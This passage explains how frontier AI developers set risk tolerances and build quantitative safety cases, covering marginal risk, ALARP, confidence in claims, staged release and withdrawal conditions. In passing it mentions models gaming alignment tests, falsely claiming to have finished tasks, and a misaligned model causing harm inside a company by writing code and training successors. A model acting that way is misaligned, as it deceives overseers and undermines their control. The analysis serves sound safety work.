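A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. For example, a company might promise tighter security once its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The threshold describes the hazard before safeguards, so it doesn't limit the residual risk. Two companies could have equally capable models and very different residual risks if one serves a thousand vetted customers and the other serves the general public.

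Stelling and colleagues say a developer should first state the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. It should then use a risk model to show that the safeguards required at each threshold would keep the risk below that limit. If the developer doesn't state a limit, outsiders can't tell whether the promised safeguards are strong enough.

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues assessed the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. A company that adopted the best existing practice for each criterion would have scored 54% overall and 39% on analysing and evaluating risk.

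These scores measure whether a commitment appears in a document, not whether the company keeps it. The criteria also come largely from a proposal by Campos and others, and Campos is one of the paper's authors. But the finding about risk tolerance doesn't depend much on the scoring system, since a reader can check whether a framework contains a measurable limit.

A more basic obstacle to setting a limit is that traditional safety practice starts with a product's intended use and foreseeable misuse, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. They sort the open problems in managing frontier AI risk into three kinds: those where experts lack a consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where companies have failed to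 apply what experts already agree on. A missing risk limit is partly the third kind, because other industries have long known that they need one, but choosing its value for a general-purpose model is harder.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) requires signatories to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. Developers can sign the voluntary code to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories must set acceptance criteria for each systemic risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over a model, and allow a safety margin. They may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it. The criteria are normally measurable tiers, but developers can define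 these by capability, without stating a probability of harm.

California's SB 53 also requires developers to publish their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for violating them. A violation is hard to show if the company never defines "acceptable" risk.

### Why a risk score is not a probability

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 40 on a risk scale where 50 is the limit. To turn this score into a probability of harm, the developer would have to show how often models with that score cause harm, or build a risk model that connects the two. The estimate would also have to account for the number of users and the strength of the safeguards. The score alone does not mean that the probability of harm is 40%, or that the risk is four-fifths of the acceptable level.

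Multiplying likelihood and severity ratings can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a company rates both from 1 to 5, with each step representing a tenfold increase. A hazard rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity scores 5. A hazard rated 2 for likelihood and 3 for severity scores 6, although its expected harm is a tenth as large.

### Marginal risk

A model's marginal risk is how much it adds to the risk that would exist without it. Suppose existing AI systems create a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and a new model would raise this to 1.1%. Its marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points. If ten companies each release such a model, the total rises to about 2%, even though every company could meet a limit of 0.2 points on marginal risk.

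The problem is worse if attackers could easily switch to a competitor's model. Withdrawing any one model would then change nothing, so each company can correctly say that its marginal risk is zero, however high the total risk is. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors.

Marginal risk is relevant to a company deciding whether a release would make the world more dangerous, but the public can't use it to judge whether the total risk is tolerable. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August report covers both absolute and marginal risk. That is better than reporting only marginal risk, as long as readers can tell which one supports the decision to release a model.

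### Disputes over how to argue better

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance, argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. Much of the work on frontier AI is about justifying the deployment of a finished model. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because test aircraft didn't crash. They want AI developers to record and justify earlier choices too, such as whether to change the training to limit knowledge of biological weapons. Otherwise a safety case may become "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision already made.

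They are right that tests at the end of development are not enough, because those tests can't show that failure rates are as low as they need to be. But a record of careful decisions doesn't establish a failure rate either, as the dispute over aviation software showed. Frontier models don't have a long enough track record to show how often a careful training process produces a safe one. The criticism also applies less to Anthropic's August report than to some earlier work, because one of Anthropic's reasons for the third claim concerns the training process.

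Another objection is that writing a safety case encourages people to look for support for a conclusion they have already chosen. Feakins and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Greenblatt, who thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. An earlier proposal was to review the safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, but Feakins and colleagues note that the UK Ministry of Defence and others rejected risk cases. Some form of opposition is still valuable, since METR's reviewers found faults in arguments even when they accepted the conclusions.

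Reviewers also need to show their evidence. METR had extensive access to private data when it assessed how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" such claims, because the field has no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. For example, it is hard to tell whether a model does well on alignment tests because training taught it to game them.

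#### ALARP without a worst case

The ALARP rule requires an estimate of how bad the harm could be. Suppose a safeguard halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, and a life is worth £2 million.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Expected deaths avoided per year | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 | £1 million |
| 1 million | 50 | £100 million |
| 8 billion | 400,000 | £800 billion |

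A safeguard that costs £10 billion a year would be grossly disproportionate in the second row and plainly required in the third. If the calculation counts future generations, almost no cost is too high. The rule then depends on a severity that nobody can establish. A regulator could instead set a fixed probability limit for each level of severity, but the highest level would still have no upper bound. Developers may also argue that an expensive safeguard would drive users to a less careful competitor, so that whether it is required depends on marginal risk again.

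#### How confident is the whole argument?

Many safety cases end with a yes-or-no claim such as "the risk is acceptable". Assessors also need to know how likely that claim is to be wrong. If an argument depends on eight claims and the developer is 95% confident in each, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 40%. If the claims are independent, it is 34%. To guarantee 99% confidence in the whole argument without assuming independence, the developer would need about 99.9% confidence in each claim.

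In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. They found this difficult, but the attempt helped them improve the argument. The case for publishing uncertain risk models is similar.

A more ambitious proposal is to estimate failure probabilities from the network's internal structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to track the structure that a model acquires during training and use it to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically, without needing to observe such a failure. If this worked, it could supply the prior confidence that testing cannot. It is still a research plan, and it would need an accurate description of the inputs the model will receive.

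### An outline of a numerical argument

Suppose a language model handles 10¹² requests a year, and a regulator tolerates a 10⁻⁴ chance of a catastrophe each year. The chance of a catastrophe must then be at most 10⁻¹⁶ per request. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 × 10¹⁶ independent tests without a catastrophe, which is as many requests as the model would handle in 30,000 years.

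A tolerance of a 10⁻⁴ chance of catastrophe per year is not especially strict. If a catastrophe means a million deaths, that tolerance allows an average of 100 deaths a year. Ten developers with the same tolerance would together have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year.

The developer can't run enough tests, so it has to treat common and catastrophic harms separately. The numbers in the rest of this example are invented, and the argument depends on these assumptions.

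| Label | Assumption | Possible support |
|---|---|---|
| A | The sampled requests resemble future ones | Recent traffic, and forecasts checked after earlier releases |
| B | The grader finds 80% of failures | Known failures planted among the replies |
| C | The model behaves the same in tests and in real use | Replayed conversations that the model can't distinguish from real ones |
| D | There is a 99.1% chance that the yearly risk of catastrophe is no higher than 10⁻⁵ | Capability tests, alignment audits and attacks on the safeguards |
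| E | If D is wrong, the yearly risk is no higher than 1% | Limits on who can use the model and what it can do |
| F | The model, safeguards and uses stay the same | A new assessment after each significant change |

#### Common harms

Suppose the developer sets a limit of one failure in 100,000 requests for a mild harm, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. It replays 10 million requests, and the grader finds 60 failures. If the failures are independent, the 95% upper bound on the expected number the grader would find is about 74. Under assumption B, dividing this by 0.8 gives an upper bound of about 93 failures, or 0.93 per 100,000 requests.

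The model narrowly passes. The typical forecasting error in OpenAI's study was a factor of 1.5, so the true rate could be 1.4 per 100,000. The developer should therefore require a wider margin before release, or start with fewer users and check the rate in real traffic. Even at 0.93 per 100,000, the full service would produce 9.3 million failures a year, so the limit makes sense only if each failure does little damage.

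#### Catastrophic harms

Ten million requests without a catastrophe provide almost no direct evidence about a limit of 10⁻¹⁶ per request, so nearly all the confidence has to come from assumptions D and E. Under those assumptions, the yearly risk is at most

0.991 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.009 × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻⁴

About nine-tenths of this risk comes from the possibility that the developer is wrong about D. This is the same worst-case reasoning as in conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), except that the developer can also limit how bad things get if its main belief is false. The confidence needed depends heavily on that limit.

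| Yearly risk of catastrophe if D is wrong | Confidence needed in D |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99.991% |
| 10% | 99.91% |
| 1% | 99.1% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

The last row looks achievable, but it requires the developer to show that even a model it has badly misjudged would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. The evidence for E should also be separate from the evidence for D. If both depend on the same monitor, a fault in that monitor could make both wrong.

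#### Limited exposure

Restricting access reduces the risk in proportion to use only if each request carries a similar, independent risk. With 10⁹ requests a year instead of 10¹², the acceptable risk per request rises to 10⁻¹³. Showing by testing alone that the risk is this low would still require 3 × 10¹³ requests, but attackers would have far fewer opportunities.

Some risks don't depend much on the number of customers. A misaligned model might do the most damage inside the company, where it writes code and helps train its successors. In its August report, Anthropic judged that catastrophic harm from external use was unlikely compared with harm from internal use. Limiting customer access would leave most of this risk in place. The developer would also have to limit the model's permissions on the company's own computers and assess the risk before internal use begins. METR (2026) argues for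 periodic assessments of the whole company instead of one-off assessments at each model release.

#### Staged release

A developer can also expand use gradually, so that each stage is small compared with all the use before it. The bootstrapping calculation for growing vehicle fleets shows how much this helps. Suppose the developer believes catastrophe is practically impossible but assumes nothing about the risk if that belief is wrong. To keep the chance of a catastrophe below 10⁻⁴ while use grows to six times the past total, the developer needs 99.983% prior confidence in that belief. If the next stage adds only a tenth of the past total, about 99.7% is enough.

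Small stages therefore help, but the calculation requires assumption F, and developers of language models release new versions every few months. A more capable version may have new ways to cause harm, so showing that it is no more dangerous is harder than showing that it makes fewer ordinary mistakes.

#### Withdrawal conditions

The developer could also promise to withdraw the model after a specified warning sign, such as one confirmed break-in or a failure rate above the tested bound. If withdrawal prevented half of the catastrophes that could occur when D is wrong, the limit in assumption E would fall from 1% to 0.5% a year, and the confidence needed in D would fall from 99.1% to 98.2%.

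To claim this benefit, the developer has to show that most catastrophes would have a warning sign, and that it would notice and act in time. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January break-in, so a promise to withdraw a model within a day of discovering an incident would have made little difference. Stelling and colleagues also found that many frameworks say only that a company "may consider" measures such as a pause, and don't make clear who has the final decision. A usable condition would specify the event, the deadline and the person with authority to shut the service down. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw the copies others have already downloaded.
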